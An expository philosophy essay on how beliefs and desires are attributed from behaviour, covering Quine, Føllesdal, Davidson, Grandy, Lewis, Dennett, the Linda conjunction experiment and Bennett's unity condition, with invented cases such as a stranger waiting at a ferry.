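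Quine suggested a way to identify signs of assent by counting responses. His linguist hears people answer questions with "Evet" or "Yok" and doesn't know which means "yes". So he waits until somebody volunteers a remark, then repeats it back to her as a question. If speakers mostly answer "Evet", then "Evet" probably means "yes". A behaviourist could then define assent as the response people usually give when somebody repeats to them what they have just said. This definition uses only sounds, their order and their frequency.

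The procedure works because people mostly say what they believe, and still believe it a few seconds later. Føllesdal could fairly point out that the linguist is relying on an assumption about belief. This alone does not make the definition circular, since the reason a test works need not be part of the test. A cook can use a thermometer without knowing why mercury rises. It matters more whether the definition picks out the right responses. Some community might have a polite formula, such as "So I said", which people use whenever anybody repeats their words, even if they have since changed their minds. The definition would count this formula as assent.

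Lying causes more trouble. Suppose the people of a village always tell strangers they have no silver, because strangers have robbed them before. A visiting linguist asks about the silver cup on the table, and everybody says "Yok". If she goes only by stimuli and responses, she will conclude that their word for silver means something else. She can discount the answers if she guesses that the villagers want to keep their silver, but then she is explaining what they say by what they want.

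A behaviourist would reply that the translator should also count what the villagers say to one another. She should, since their dispositions do vary with the audience. But she now has two sets of answers, and she needs a reason to base her translation on what the villagers tell one another instead of what they tell her. The obvious reason is that they are candid with one another, and being candid means saying what one believes.

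B. F. Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* (1957) offers behaviourists another approach. Skinner treated speech as behaviour that other people reinforce, so that a child comes to say "yes" in the sort of circumstances in which listeners have rewarded it. Place (1981) defended the book in *Skinner's Verbal Behavior I*. He guessed that for every person who had read the book, at least a dozen had read only Noam Chomsky's review and concluded that Skinner had nothing to contribute. Skinner's work appealed to Place partly because Skinner's descriptions of speech avoid intensional contexts.

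On an account like Skinner's, nobody has to know in advance which sounds are assent, but it is difficult to say what listeners reward. Parents reward "yes" when they *think* it is the true answer, not whenever it is true. They also reward a polite "yes" to "Did you like your present?" whatever the child thought of the present. A follower of Skinner could explain the parents' habits as the result of what other people once rewarded in them. But the account would then have to cover the whole community at once, and could no longer treat assent as a simple starting point.

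The joint definitions Schlosser recommends to behaviourists would also cover everything at once. The theory could include assent, since a belief that a sentence is true and a wish to answer truthfully tend to produce assent when somebody asks whether the sentence is true. So Føllesdal's point about assent doesn't exclude a joint definition, although a behaviourist may not be entitled to one. But it does undermine the role Quine gave to assent. If we can identify assent only through a theory that also covers belief and desire, we cannot have assent as evidence before we begin to theorise about them.

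### Perception and reception

Ludwig Wittgenstein made famous a drawing that people can see as either a duck or a hare. Føllesdal used it to show that two people can receive the same stimuli and have different perceptions. Reception happens at the sense organs, while perception involves taking what is there to be something, such as a duck.

Suppose that Anna and Bela look at the drawing from the same spot, so that the same pattern of light reaches them both. A linguist asks each of them "Hare?", and Anna says yes while Bela says no. If the linguist can use only stimuli and responses, she has to record that the word "hare" has a different stimulus meaning for each of them. But Anna and Bela may agree completely about which animals are hares. In that case, the linguist has mistaken a difference in what they see for a difference in their vocabulary.

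Ambiguous drawings are rare, and a linguist could leave them out, but differences in training have a similar effect. A radiologist sees a fracture on an X-ray where her patient sees only grey smudges, and they will answer a question about it differently even if they stand side by side.

Føllesdal took from Husserl the idea that perceivers contribute something to their experience. On his reading, a complex set of anticipations, many of which we never notice, directs an experience at an object. Someone who sees a cup from the front expects it to have a back, and expects to see the back if she turns the cup round. What happens at her sense organs limits what she can go on anticipating, but it does not supply the anticipations. In the Filosofisk supplement interview, Føllesdal contrasts this "active structuring" with the naive view that objects simply impress themselves on a passive mind. Anticipations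 can also be wrong. The cup may turn out to be half a cup glued to a board, or there may never have been anything there, but her experience was still directed. Raleigh's search could be directed at El Dorado for the same reason. Since every object has more properties than anyone has discovered, people looking at the same object will anticipate somewhat different things. Husserl thought we can partly make up for this through empathy, by trying to grasp how things appear from another person's perspective.

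A behaviourist can accept the distinction and say that perceiving consists of reception plus further dispositions. If somebody asked Anna to point to the animal's ears, she would point to the two long shapes at the side of the drawing, which Bela would call a bill. If they had to finish the picture, Anna would add the body of a hare and Bela the body of a duck. Husserl's account makes this reply rather attractive, because people who anticipate something tend to look for it and be surprised if it isn't there.

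The reply shows that the drawing is not a counterexample to the determination claim. A counterexample would need two people who saw the drawing differently but would have behaved alike whatever anyone asked them or did to them. However, the reply is open to the circularity objection if it is meant as a definition of seeing a hare, because Anna will add the hare's body only if she wants to cooperate and has understood the instructions.

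Another problem is specific to perception. Asking "Is it a hare?" can make someone see the hare, so Bela may be disposed to answer yes while he is still seeing a duck. "What do you see?" would be a safer question because it does not suggest either animal to the hearer, but a behaviourist would have to explain this neutrality without mentioning what comes to the hearer's mind.

Føllesdal thought that even if stimuli do not settle what Bela sees, the linguist should not describe his surroundings simply as they look to her. He associated this mistake with the British philosopher Peter Winch, who held that we live in a reality to which we have already given meaning. A linguist who had only ever seen the hare in the drawing would conclude that Bela did not know the word. Føllesdal saw merit in Quine's behaviourism here, because it tries to minimise the discrepancies that arise when people perceive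 the world differently. He wanted to keep this advantage and still say something about perception. The linguist can do both by treating "Bela sees a duck" as a hypothesis and checking it against what Bela says and does. People do something similar in ordinary life. Føllesdal remarked in the interview that a blind person does not think he inhabits an invisible world of his own, but knows that he lives in the same visible world as everybody else and cannot see it.

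### Action and bodily movement

Føllesdal also thought Quine needed a theory of action in addition to a description of behaviour. Two people at an auction may raise an arm in the same way, one to bid for a wardrobe and the other to wave to a friend. Asking a question and assenting to it are actions too, so a linguist who recorded only movements and noises would have no record of either.

However, there is an alternative to describing behaviour as bodily movement or as action. Psychologists have long classified behaviour by its effects, which requires no mention of purposes. Skinner, for example, counted anything a rat did that pushed the lever down as a lever press, whichever paw it used. This would answer Hamlyn's complaint that no fixed series of movements makes up posting a letter, because any behaviour that puts a letter into a postbox could count as posting it.

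Classifying behaviour by its effects works well for a rat in a box, but less well when actions fail or have unintended effects. A man who puts his letter into a disused postbox has tried to post it, although it will never arrive. If an auctioneer mistakes a woman's wave to her friend for a bid, she may buy a wardrobe without having bid for it. Speech is especially hard to classify this way, because a successful liar has the same effect on his listener as an honest speaker who is believed, and an honest speaker whom nobody believes does not have that effect.

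Considering more of the women's dispositions would help here too. If the auctioneer had overlooked the raised arm, the bidder would have raised hers a second time, whereas the other woman would have tried to catch her friend's eye. So a behaviourist can say that the difference between bidding and waving is a difference in dispositions. It is much harder to say which dispositions amount to bidding, because the bidder will persist only while she wants the wardrobe and thinks the auctioneer has not seen her. The same problem arises for Tolman and Pepper's definition of purpose.

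### Evidence that bears on several theories

In *Intentionality and Behaviorism*, Føllesdal calls for a comprehensive theory of human beings that includes theories of action, meaning and communication, reference, and knowledge. These theories are connected, so evidence for one is also evidence for the others. He had been working on some of them separately, and his publications include papers on the indeterminacy of translation (1973), phenomenology, for a handbook of perception (1974), and the explanation of action (1980).

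An invented example shows how the connections might work. A linguist is walking with a shepherd whose language she is learning. He looks up at a white patch on the hillside and says "Tavi". She can see that the patch is snow, and guesses that "tavi" means snow. But then the shepherd whistles for his dog and starts to climb. He would not need a dog to collect snow, so she supposes that he is going to collect some sheep. If so, he probably took the patch for sheep, and "tavi" probably means sheep. When he reaches the patch, he prods it with his stick, laughs, and comes back down, so she infers that he now knows it is snow.

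From evidence about the shepherd's action, the linguist has learned something about his perception and about the meaning of a word. The next morning he peers into the fog, where she can see nothing, and says "Tavi". She now uses the word's meaning to work out what he has seen.

The linguist would have learned less from stimuli and responses alone. The shepherd would say "Tavi" again if the same light from the distant patch of snow reached his eyes, so the snow belongs to the stimulus meaning of the word just as sheep do. Carnap faced the same problem with Karl, who mistook a fox for a dog. Once the linguist has a theory of what the shepherd is doing, she can treat his remark as a mistake about the patch and leave it out of her account of the word.

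The dependence of belief on desire made definitions circular, but two hypotheses can still be evidence for each other. A crossword solver who is unsure of two crossing answers can become more confident of both when their shared letter matches, because each answer also has its own clue. Likewise, the linguist has the shepherd's whistle and his climb as evidence before she knows what "tavi" means. She must still assume that his actions make sense given what he sees and wants. *Intentionality and rationality* (Føllesdal, 1986) discusses what status such assumptions should have.

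Quine could have accepted much of this. He already held that theories are connected, since he thought we test statements in groups. He could also have allowed the linguist to talk about what the shepherd sees and wants as a convenience, as astronomers talk about sunrise. But an astronomer can describe what really happens at sunrise, and explain why the sky gets lighter, without saying that the sun rises. If the linguist records only that the shepherd made a high-pitched sound, that a dog ran up and that the shepherd then moved uphill, she loses her reason for connecting these events with the word "tavi". Quine would need to show that she could recover the connection from sounds and movements alone.

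Quine's indeterminacy thesis is that several incompatible translations fit all the facts. Føllesdal, who gave three arguments for the thesis at Uppsala, thought it would still hold after theories of perception and action were added to Quine's account.

### Definition, determination and public evidence

Føllesdal's argument, like Chisholm's, is a problem for the definition claim, but it concerns how the behaviour is described rather than the conditions under which a belief leads to it. A definition has to describe the behaviour in non-mental words, and much of the behaviour that distinguishes people's more complicated beliefs is speech. Someone who believes that the last train has left may act just like someone who believes that it is running very late, until a stranger asks them about it. If a behaviourist cannot call their replies answers, or say that they assent to anything, she can describe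 the replies only as noises.

This does not prove that a definition is impossible. But a joint definition would have to cover perceptions, actions and assent as well as beliefs and desires, so behaviourists can at best hope that one exists.

The determination claim is in a much better position. Omar, who thinks that anybody with all of Ruth's dispositions must share her beliefs, can accept all of Føllesdal's premises. Anna and Bela receive the same stimuli but would finish the drawing differently. The two women at the auction make the same movement but would react differently if the auctioneer looked away. Each pair shares some behavioural facts but not others, whereas the determination claim is about people who share all of them. We may need mental concepts to find the pattern in someone's dispositions, but it does not follow that her beliefs depend on anything besides them.

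Føllesdal also did not have to suppose that beliefs involve special objects. He doubted that science needs propositions, the abstract things that some philosophers take us to believe. He could doubt this and still insist on intentional concepts because, as Lindström and Rabinowicz point out, using an intensional concept is not obviously the same as assuming that there are intensional entities. A linguist can say that the shepherd believes there are sheep on the hill without supposing that there is a proposition in addition to the shepherd, the hill and any sheep. Lindström and Rabinowicz made the point against one of Føllesdal's own arguments for indeterminacy, which is weaker if using intensional concepts is separate from assuming intensional entities.

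Føllesdal could also accept that all our evidence about other minds is public. Evidence is public if anyone in the right position can observe it, even if we can't describe it in non-mental words. The radiologist needs training and some knowledge of bones to describe part of an X-ray film as a fracture, but a colleague who thinks she is wrong can examine the same film. Similarly, others can observe the shepherd's walk up the hill, even if the linguist describes it as going to collect sheep. Føllesdal needed evidence only to be public, whereas Quine also wanted it to be free of mental concepts.

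Føllesdal held a stronger view about language, which he called "Man Made Meaning". In the Filosofisk supplement interview, he says that what we call meaning is a product of the evidence available to us when we try to communicate. People communicate by adjusting their ways of talking and behaving to one another, not by grasping the same concept. To do this, they use evidence about the world and about how others experience it. Quine's stimuli and responses left out the evidence about how others experience the world.

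At Uppsala Føllesdal distinguished linguistic meaning from "meaning in the head", which is what a speaker has in mind. He was replying to John Searle, who had argued that because speakers know what they mean, their words must have a definite content. Føllesdal answered that speakers have direct knowledge, at most, of what is in their heads, and that linguistic meaning is wholly a product of publicly available evidence. He did not extend this claim about linguistic meaning to thoughts. On his view, a translation could fit all the public evidence and still fail to capture what the speaker wanted to convey.

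Lindström and Rabinowicz were not persuaded that public evidence fixes even the meaning of words. They suggested that the linguistic meaning of an expression may just sum up what people generally mean by it, in which case statements about linguistic meaning are partly statements about minds. We have only public evidence for our hypotheses about meaning, but something else might help to make them true. Ingrid, who thinks that beliefs are sentences stored in the brain, reasoned the same way about belief.

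Føllesdal could reply that language is a social institution. We learn words from what other people say and do, and a difference that never showed in public could not pass from one speaker to the next. This is a good reason to think that such a difference does not affect how well somebody speaks the language. It is a weaker reason to think that the difference does not affect meaning, because children might all bring the same untaught habits of thought to the words they learn.

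### Quine's later behaviourism

In *Developments in Quine's Behaviorism*, Føllesdal (2011) reports that his teacher Quine insisted all his life that he was a behaviourist but did not always mean the same thing by it. For a short time Quine was an "ontological behaviorist", who held that there is nothing mental. Very early on he switched to the view that behaviour provides our only evidence for the mental. Føllesdal traces this second view to Quine's empiricism, on which all knowledge of the world, including other people, reaches us through the senses. Quine called behaviourism "only an intersubjective empiricism".

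Quine's account of the evidence also changed. *Word and Object* described the evidence in terms of stimuli, whereas perception and the way we divide the world into objects have a crucial role in his latest works. Føllesdal attributes the change to Quine's acute awareness of problems. One problem is that stimuli at the sense organs, though physical events, are not public in ordinary life. When a father teaches his daughter the word "rain", neither can see what is happening on the other's retinas, but both can see the rain, and each can see that the other has noticed it. If evidence about language has to be available to the people who learn and teach it, that evidence has to include facts of this kind.

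In *Pursuit of Truth* (1990), Quine describes a parent teaching a child an observation sentence. The parent has to judge whether the child perceives that it is raining, and does so by imagining herself in the child's place. This is close to the empathy that Føllesdal found in Husserl.

Føllesdal had long urged that a theory of language needs perception as well as reception, so he naturally stressed this side of Quine's development. Verhaegh, writing about Quine's 1980 lectures, stresses his demand that mental terms stay close to behaviour. The two readings are compatible, but Verhaegh's Quine is a little stricter, because the evidence claim by itself doesn't require mental terms to stay close to behaviour.

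In a 1987 article quoted by Lindström and Rabinowicz, Quine allowed psychologists to choose whether to be behaviourists but added that "in linguistics one has no choice". We learn to speak by watching others and having them correct us, and he compared the occasions for correction to checkpoints. As long as a speaker passes every checkpoint, her mental life between them makes no difference to her mastery of the language.

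By 1990 Quine accepted that mental words group physical events in ways that no physical vocabulary can reproduce. Every perceiving that it is raining is an event in somebody's nervous system, but these events have nothing in common except that they are perceivings that it is raining. This rules out the definition claim. Quine still thought that the natural sciences could manage without such groupings and should keep them out of their strictest statements. Føllesdal could agree about physics, but he held that anyone who studies human beings needs these groupings to describe the evidence.

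## How behaviour is interpreted to attribute belief and desire

People routinely attribute beliefs and desires to one another without being able to define either. They do it by interpretation, assigning beliefs, desires and meanings together so that a person's behaviour makes sense. The steps are easiest to follow when the interpreter starts out knowing very little.

### A stranger at the ferry

Liv sells tickets from a kiosk on a harbour quay. A stranger walks onto the quay with a bag. He reads the timetable, which lists ferries at two, four and six, looks at his watch and sits down on a bench. When the two o'clock ferry comes into view, he stands up, points towards it and says "Orlu". Liv has never heard the language. She has only seen him turn his head towards a board, so "reads" is already an interpretation, which she may have to withdraw.

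Liv begins with his beliefs, because she can see most of what he sees. The air is clear and he is facing the ferry, so he presumably believes that a boat is coming. The ferry also has a new engine, but she doesn't attribute that belief to him, since he couldn't have learned it from anything on the quay. She guesses that "orlu" means "ferry".

These beliefs don't explain why he is waiting, so Liv also attributes to him a desire to cross to the island, which would explain both the bag and the bench. She can now predict that he will board when the ramp comes down.

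He doesn't. He stands at the rail until the last passenger has come off, says "Orlu na", and goes back to the bench. Some part of Liv's account was wrong, but the failed prediction does not show which part, so she could change any of several things.

| What Liv changes | Her new account | What he should do at four o'clock |
|---|---|---|
| His desire | He has come to meet somebody. | Watch the passengers again |
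| His belief about the ferry | He thinks the two o'clock goes to the wrong island. | Go aboard |
| His belief about tickets | He thinks he needs a ticket and doesn't know where to buy one. | Look for a ticket office |
| The assumption that he acts on his beliefs and desires | He wanted to board and thought he could, but just stood there. | Nothing in particular |

When Liv interprets a man's behaviour, she has good reason to be slow to give up the assumption that he acts on his beliefs and desires. Without it, any beliefs and desires she attributed to him would be compatible with anything he did, and she would have no idea what to expect next.

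At four o'clock he watches the passengers again and stays on the quay, so he has probably come to meet somebody. This also helps Liv translate "orlu". "Na" may well mean "no" or "not". If "orlu" means "ferry", he said that there was no ferry while one lay ten metres in front of him. If it means something like "she's coming", he said that she had not come. Liv therefore changes her translation rather than conclude that he failed to see the ferry.

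She could revise any part of her account, including her description of what she saw. Perhaps he can't read the timetable and was only looking at the lettering. But she can't revise everything at once, because she needs most of the account to work out what would follow from changing the rest.

The six o'clock ferry does not run that day. Liv has pinned a notice about this to the kiosk door, but the stranger has not been near it and could not have read it anyway. He sits watching the water until after seven. What did he believe about the six o'clock ferry?

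### Charity and humanity

The American philosopher Donald Davidson called Liv's task radical interpretation, because the interpreter starts without knowing what the speaker's words mean or what in particular he believes. Rabinowicz and Osterberg (1980) report that he regarded it as a development of Quine's "radical translation", and that the interpreter can take none of the components of her account as given in advance. Quine's linguist matches foreign sentences with sentences of her own. Davidson's interpreter instead states when each foreign sentence is true, for example:

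"Orlu", said by a speaker at a time, is true if and only if the person he is expecting is arriving at that time.

To find such conditions, Liv needs to know what the stranger believes when he says "Orlu". Yet she can learn his more detailed beliefs only from what he says. Davidson deals with this circularity by assuming that speakers are mostly right. If the stranger accepts a sentence when a certain thing is happening in front of him, and he is usually right about what is in front of him, then the sentence is probably about that thing.

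This assumption is the principle of charity, a term the philosopher N. L. Wilson introduced in 1959. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into coherence and correspondence. Coherence requires the interpreter to find the speaker's attitudes largely consistent. Correspondence requires her to find his beliefs about his surroundings largely true by her own judgement. Liv relied on correspondence when she refused to interpret him as denying that there was a ferry in front of him.

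Davidson later admitted that "charity" was a misnomer. It sounds like an optional kindness, but he thought that nobody could interpret without it. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, takes as his motto Davidson's remark that making sense of people, however oddly they behave, requires finding "a great deal of reason and truth in them". Suppose Liv said that the stranger believes the ferry is late, but also that he believes ferries grow on trees, taste sweet and never go near water. She would have no reason left to call the first belief a belief about ferries. On Davidson's view, we can recognise a person's mistake only because we agree with them about much else. In a doctoral thesis defending Davidson, Banner similarly argues that we can judge people irrational only against a background of beliefs we share with them.

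A weakness of the ferry example is that the stranger may be pointing at the ferry. If so, he has a belief about that object even if he takes it for an enormous fruit. Philosophers call this a relational belief, because it depends on his relation to a particular thing. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that interpreters don't need charity to ascribe either relational beliefs or "notional" beliefs, which depend on sharing concepts. His argument is stronger for relational beliefs, because pointing can show which object the stranger's belief is about without showing what he takes the object to be.

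Davidson wanted interpreters to make speakers right where that was plausible, and allowed for mistakes that the interpreters could explain. If Liv applied charity more crudely, she would misinterpret the stranger's behaviour. She knows that the six o'clock ferry isn't coming, so to make him right she would have to say that he knows it too, and then invent another reason for him to stay, such as a liking for sea air.

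In 1973 another American philosopher, Richard Grandy, proposed a principle of humanity that deals with such mistakes directly. It requires the interpreter to make the relations among a person's beliefs, his desires and the world as similar to her own as possible. So Liv should ask what she would have believed if she had seen the timetable but not the notice. She would have expected a ferry at six. Attributing this false belief to the stranger explains why he waited, without adding any new desire.

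In Grandy's example, Paul has just arrived at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him is not a philosopher and has water in his martini glass. The only man drinking a martini is in the garden, where Paul cannot see him, and he happens to be a philosopher. An interpreter who cared only about making Paul right would take him to be talking about the man in the garden. Grandy's interpreter would say that Paul is talking about the man in front of him and has made two understandable mistakes about him.

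The principle of humanity is the better rule for interpreting ordinary errors. However, the interpreter using it judges other people by herself, so it is only as reliable as her understanding of how she would react. It also gives little guidance about creatures whose senses and needs are very different from ours.

### Lewis's constraints and Dennett's stance

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis asks how the physical facts about a person settle what he believes, desires and means, and proposes six constraints on the answer. He supposes that we know all the physical facts about a man, including what goes on inside his body. Liv will never know that much about anyone, but Lewis was not giving advice to people like Liv.

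- **Charity:** the man believes and desires what he ought to, given his life history.
- **Rationalisation:** his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- **Truthfulness:** the meanings of his sentences fit a convention, among the speakers of his language, of trying to say only what is true.
- **Generativity:** a finite and reasonably simple set of rules assigns meanings to his sentences.
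- **Manifestation:** the beliefs he would express in his own language normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- **Triangle:** his beliefs and desires come out the same whether we state them in our language or translate them from his.

Lewis's principle of charity differs from Davidson's. It allows any false belief that the man's evidence and training would lead him to, so it is close to Grandy's principle of humanity. Davidson started from the sentences a speaker holds true, whereas Lewis thought it better to settle beliefs and desires first, from behaviour and life history, and then look for meanings. Liv followed something like Lewis's order, since she first decided that the stranger was meeting somebody and then changed her translation of "orlu".

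Lewis's order has the advantage that an interpreter can start it with infants and animals, whereas Davidson denied that creatures without language have beliefs. Lewis's order works less well for complicated beliefs. If the stranger thinks that the ferry company raised its fares to pay for the new engine, he may show it only by saying so.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett turned the same ideas into a method of prediction. We can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up, or from what it was designed to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring. We can also take what Dennett called the intentional stance, and treat the thing as a rational agent. To do this, we work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, then predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. The stranger ought to believe that a ferry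 is due at six, so we predict that he will wait.

Labinaz, in *Rationality in Linguistic Interpretation*, observes that Quine, Davidson and Dennett all see a necessary connection between interpreting people and crediting them with some rationality. This leaves open how much rationality is enough.

### Føllesdal's four theses

Føllesdal took up this question in *Understanding and Rationality* (1981), in "The Status of Rationality Assumptions in Interpretation and in the Explanation of Action" (1982), and again in his 1986 paper on intentionality and rationality. Philosophers had given strikingly different answers. According to the 1982 abstract, reproduced on PhilPeople's *Dagfinn Føllesdal*, Davidson and William Dray regarded rationality assumptions as necessary, Hempel as empirical, Karl Popper as superfluous, and Alan Donagan as false. After distinguishing several notions of rationality,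 Føllesdal defended four theses of his own:

1. Some degree of rationality is necessary.
2. Explanations of actions should always include the agent's reasons, even where purely causal factors would be enough to explain them.
3. Explanations should not seek to maximise rationality.
4. People strive to be rational.

An explanation can give a sufficient cause of behaviour and still leave out what the behaviour was about, so the second thesis is less odd than it may seem. Suppose a guest shouts at her host, and drink and exhaustion were enough to cause the outburst. She also thought he had insulted her sister. We would need to mention this belief to explain what she was shouting about.

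Føllesdal agrees with Davidson in his first thesis but disagrees in his third. Suppose that the stranger is still on the bench at nine o'clock. Liv could interpret him as perfectly rational by supposing that he is studying the night-time habits of gulls. But he is much more likely to be tired and unwilling to admit that he has waited for hours for nothing. If explanations should not maximise rationality, Liv should choose the likelier account, although it makes him seem less sensible. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Davidson came to prefer speaking of optimising agreement between interpreter and speaker rather than maximising it. But for Føllesdal, how much rationality to attribute depends on what we know about the particular person, including what he could perceive. This fits his warning that linguists should not describe a speaker's surroundings simply as they themselves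 see them.

The fourth thesis explains how people can often be irrational and still strive for rationality. Føllesdal treated this striving as a second-order disposition. A first-order disposition to be rational would be a tendency to reason and act well. The second-order disposition is a tendency to correct oneself after noticing that one has reasoned or acted badly, for instance because somebody has pointed it out in terms one can understand.

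In the Filosofisk supplement interview, Føllesdal described the committee that planned the University of Oslo's Blindern campus. Its members wanted buildings that met every user's needs, but never thought of people in wheelchairs. The university later had to add ramps, which cost much more than including them from the start would have. He was making a point about ethics, but the example also applies to attributing belief and desire. An interpreter who looked only at the original plans might conclude that the committee did not care about people in wheelchairs. Learning how its members reacted to the omission would help the interpreter tell whether they had simply overlooked wheelchair users.

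### How much irrationality an interpreter can allow

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an experiment about an imaginary woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85 per cent chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second cannot be more probable than the first:

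$$P(A \text{ and } B) \leq P(A)$$

A charitable interpreter will first look for a misunderstanding. The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore gave another group the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57 per cent still made the error. The students may also have taken "probable" to mean something like "believable", but when the experimenters asked a further group which statement they would bet on, 56 per cent chose the feminist bank teller. Misunderstanding may explain some of the original answers, but many students seem to have made a mistake about probability.

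An interpreter can attribute this mistake to the students and still tell what they believe. They know what a bank teller is, and would agree that a feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The mistake also has a plausible explanation. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge how probable something is by how well it matches the description, and Linda sounds like a feminist. Føllesdal's third thesis permits this interpretation, and so does Grandy's principle, since most interpreters find the wrong answer tempting themselves.

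Errors of another kind would be much harder to allow. Suppose a man says "The cup is white and chipped" but denies that the cup is white, and does the same whenever he joins two statements with "and", even after other people question him. Liv would have no reason to think that he meant *and* by the word. So a person can make any number of errors, as long as the rest of his behaviour makes clear what they are about. David Henderson, a philosopher of social science, accordingly treats charity as a rule for the first draft of a translation. Once the interpreter has a draft, she can attribute irrational beliefs if the evidence supports doing so.

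*Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative* (2008) goes further and denies that explaining people's actions by their reasons requires any normative standards of rationality. These standards typically include the axioms of probability and the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Linda's case supports much of this claim, because a psychologist who expects people to judge by resemblance will predict the students' answers better than one who assumes that they follow the axioms. But her explanation still requires some coherence between what the students believe about Linda and what they say.

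The experiment also tests Føllesdal's fourth thesis. Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students two arguments. The correct one was that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The other was that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller, because she resembles an active feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. 65 per cent of the students found the incorrect argument more convincing.

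Føllesdal could answer that these students had not yet noticed that they were being irrational. This is fair, but if everyone who fails to correct himself counts as not having noticed, nothing could refute the thesis. Testing it requires some independent sign that a person has noticed. Føllesdal could also point out that the error depends on how the problem is presented. When a question about a health survey asked for percentages, 65 per cent of respondents gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When the question asked how many men out of a hundred, only about 25 per cent made this error. This result is encouraging for Føllesdal, although it shows people avoiding a mistake rather than correcting one.

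### Whether interpretation finds beliefs or makes up what they are

Liv may be finding out what the stranger believes, if he has his beliefs whether or not anyone could work out what they are. Alternatively, having those beliefs may consist in being interpretable as having them, a view philosophers call interpretationism. Davidson and Dennett both held versions of it. Davidson thought that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a person's beliefs is all there is to learn.

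Interpretationists think the stranger has the beliefs assigned to him by the interpretation that best fits the rules, whether or not anybody arrives at that interpretation. Liv's opinion doesn't create his beliefs, so she may get them wrong, and he would have had them even if she had been off sick that day.

For an interpretationist, charity is part of what makes a belief the belief it is. McGinn thinks this has an absurd consequence. If nobody could have beliefs without being mostly right, then traditional sceptical worries, such as whether there is an external world, could not even arise. Davidson accepted something like this, and thought it a reason not to take the sceptic seriously. McGinn's argument will therefore persuade only people who are already sure that we could be wrong about nearly everything. His objection doesn't apply to the first view, on which charity is a rule of method,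 because assuming that speakers are mostly right would be good advice even if a few of them were wrong about nearly everything.

Føllesdal seems closer to the first view about thoughts, since he allowed that a translation could fit all the public evidence and still miss what the speaker had in mind.

Interpretationism gives behaviourists a way to keep the determination claim. If the best interpretation depends only on a person's dispositions to behave, then an interpreter applies the same rules to the same evidence for two people with the same dispositions. Any interpretation that fits one therefore fits the other equally well, even if several rival translations fit them both. Ingrid said that two people could share all their dispositions but differ in a sentence stored in the brain. An interpretationist who thinks only dispositions matter will answer that they still believe the same things.

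The definition claim fails because the rules of interpretation use many mental and evaluative words. Lewis's principle of charity refers to what a person *ought* to believe, and the principle of rationalisation refers to good reasons. The rules also apply to all of a person's attitudes together, so they cannot be used to translate "the stranger believes that a ferry is due at six" into a statement about movements and noises. Omar, who thinks that dispositions settle belief but cannot be used to define it, could use interpretationism to explain how they settle it.

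However, not every interpretationist accepts that the best interpretation depends only on dispositions. Lewis started from all the physical facts, and two people with the same dispositions might differ internally. Davidson gave weight to the objects that cause a speaker's beliefs, and these can also differ when the dispositions are the same.

### Bennett's condition

If being interpretable were enough for having beliefs, a thermostat would have beliefs. We could say that it "wants" the room to be at 68 degrees, "thinks" that closing its switch will warm the room, and so closes it. Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance towards thermostats. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, thinks we can learn something by doing so, but that the resulting account is false.

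His reason is that one physical account covers exactly the same behaviour. The switch closes whenever its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens whenever it rises to 70. Bennett therefore proposes what he calls the unity condition. A system's intentionality is genuine only if:

- some class of its inputs and outputs falls under a single intentional account, on which the system did what it did each time because it thought this was the way to get one kind of goal; and
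- no single mechanistic generalisation covers that class.

A fox seems to satisfy the condition. It gets food by running, digging, leaping and keeping still, in response to all sorts of sights, smells and sounds. These episodes probably have no physical feature in common that the rest of its behaviour lacks. In each, the fox wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. This lets us predict that it will go after a rabbit *somehow*, which we could not do from a list of its muscles and nerves. Bennett thinks that this justifies talking about beliefs better than our ignorance of the fox's chemistry, which would be only an excuse.

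The thermostat at least has the right structure for belief and desire. The American philosopher Ned Block described a vending machine in which a Coke costs a dime, payable as two nickels, and he compared the machine's state after the first nickel to a desire for another. Bennett replies that the machine does nothing that we could say it "thinks" will get it a nickel, so it lacks the most basic feature of a believer.

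A generalisation is mechanistic, in the sense used here, if it connects inputs of one sensory kind with movements of one motor kind. The fox's inputs belong together only because each is *evidence* that the fox can get food by doing something, and evidence is not a sensory kind. Whether inputs are of one sensory kind depends on how the animal perceives them. If an animal always seems to know when others are frightened, but detects the same smell in each case, its inputs are of one sensory kind.

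Suppose we see a chameleon catch a fly with its tongue, and we think that it wants the fly and believes that this is the way to get it. We then discover that one simple mechanism ties the tongue's movement to the fly's position. Bennett expects thoughtful people to react with "Oh, so that's all it was!", and takes this reaction as evidence for his condition. The condition is a matter of degree, so an animal with only a few such mechanisms would be a borderline case.

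Davidson understood Bennett to mean that an animal could no longer count as having beliefs once we discovered a single mechanism. Bennett answers that the mechanism's existence matters, whether or not we know about it. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies could still be acting on beliefs. Bennett replies that if the creature makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, there is no strong reason to credit it with beliefs. If it makes that movement in response to many different clues, it may well have beliefs, but then it also satisfies his condition.

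The condition can also help decide *which* beliefs an animal has. Suppose a monkey gives a certain cry when a leopard is near, and the other monkeys climb trees. The monkey may be trying only to make them climb, or to make them believe there is a leopard nearby. If it sometimes cries when all the monkeys within earshot are visibly in trees already, wanting them to climb can't explain every cry, but wanting to inform them might, provided no simpler account does.

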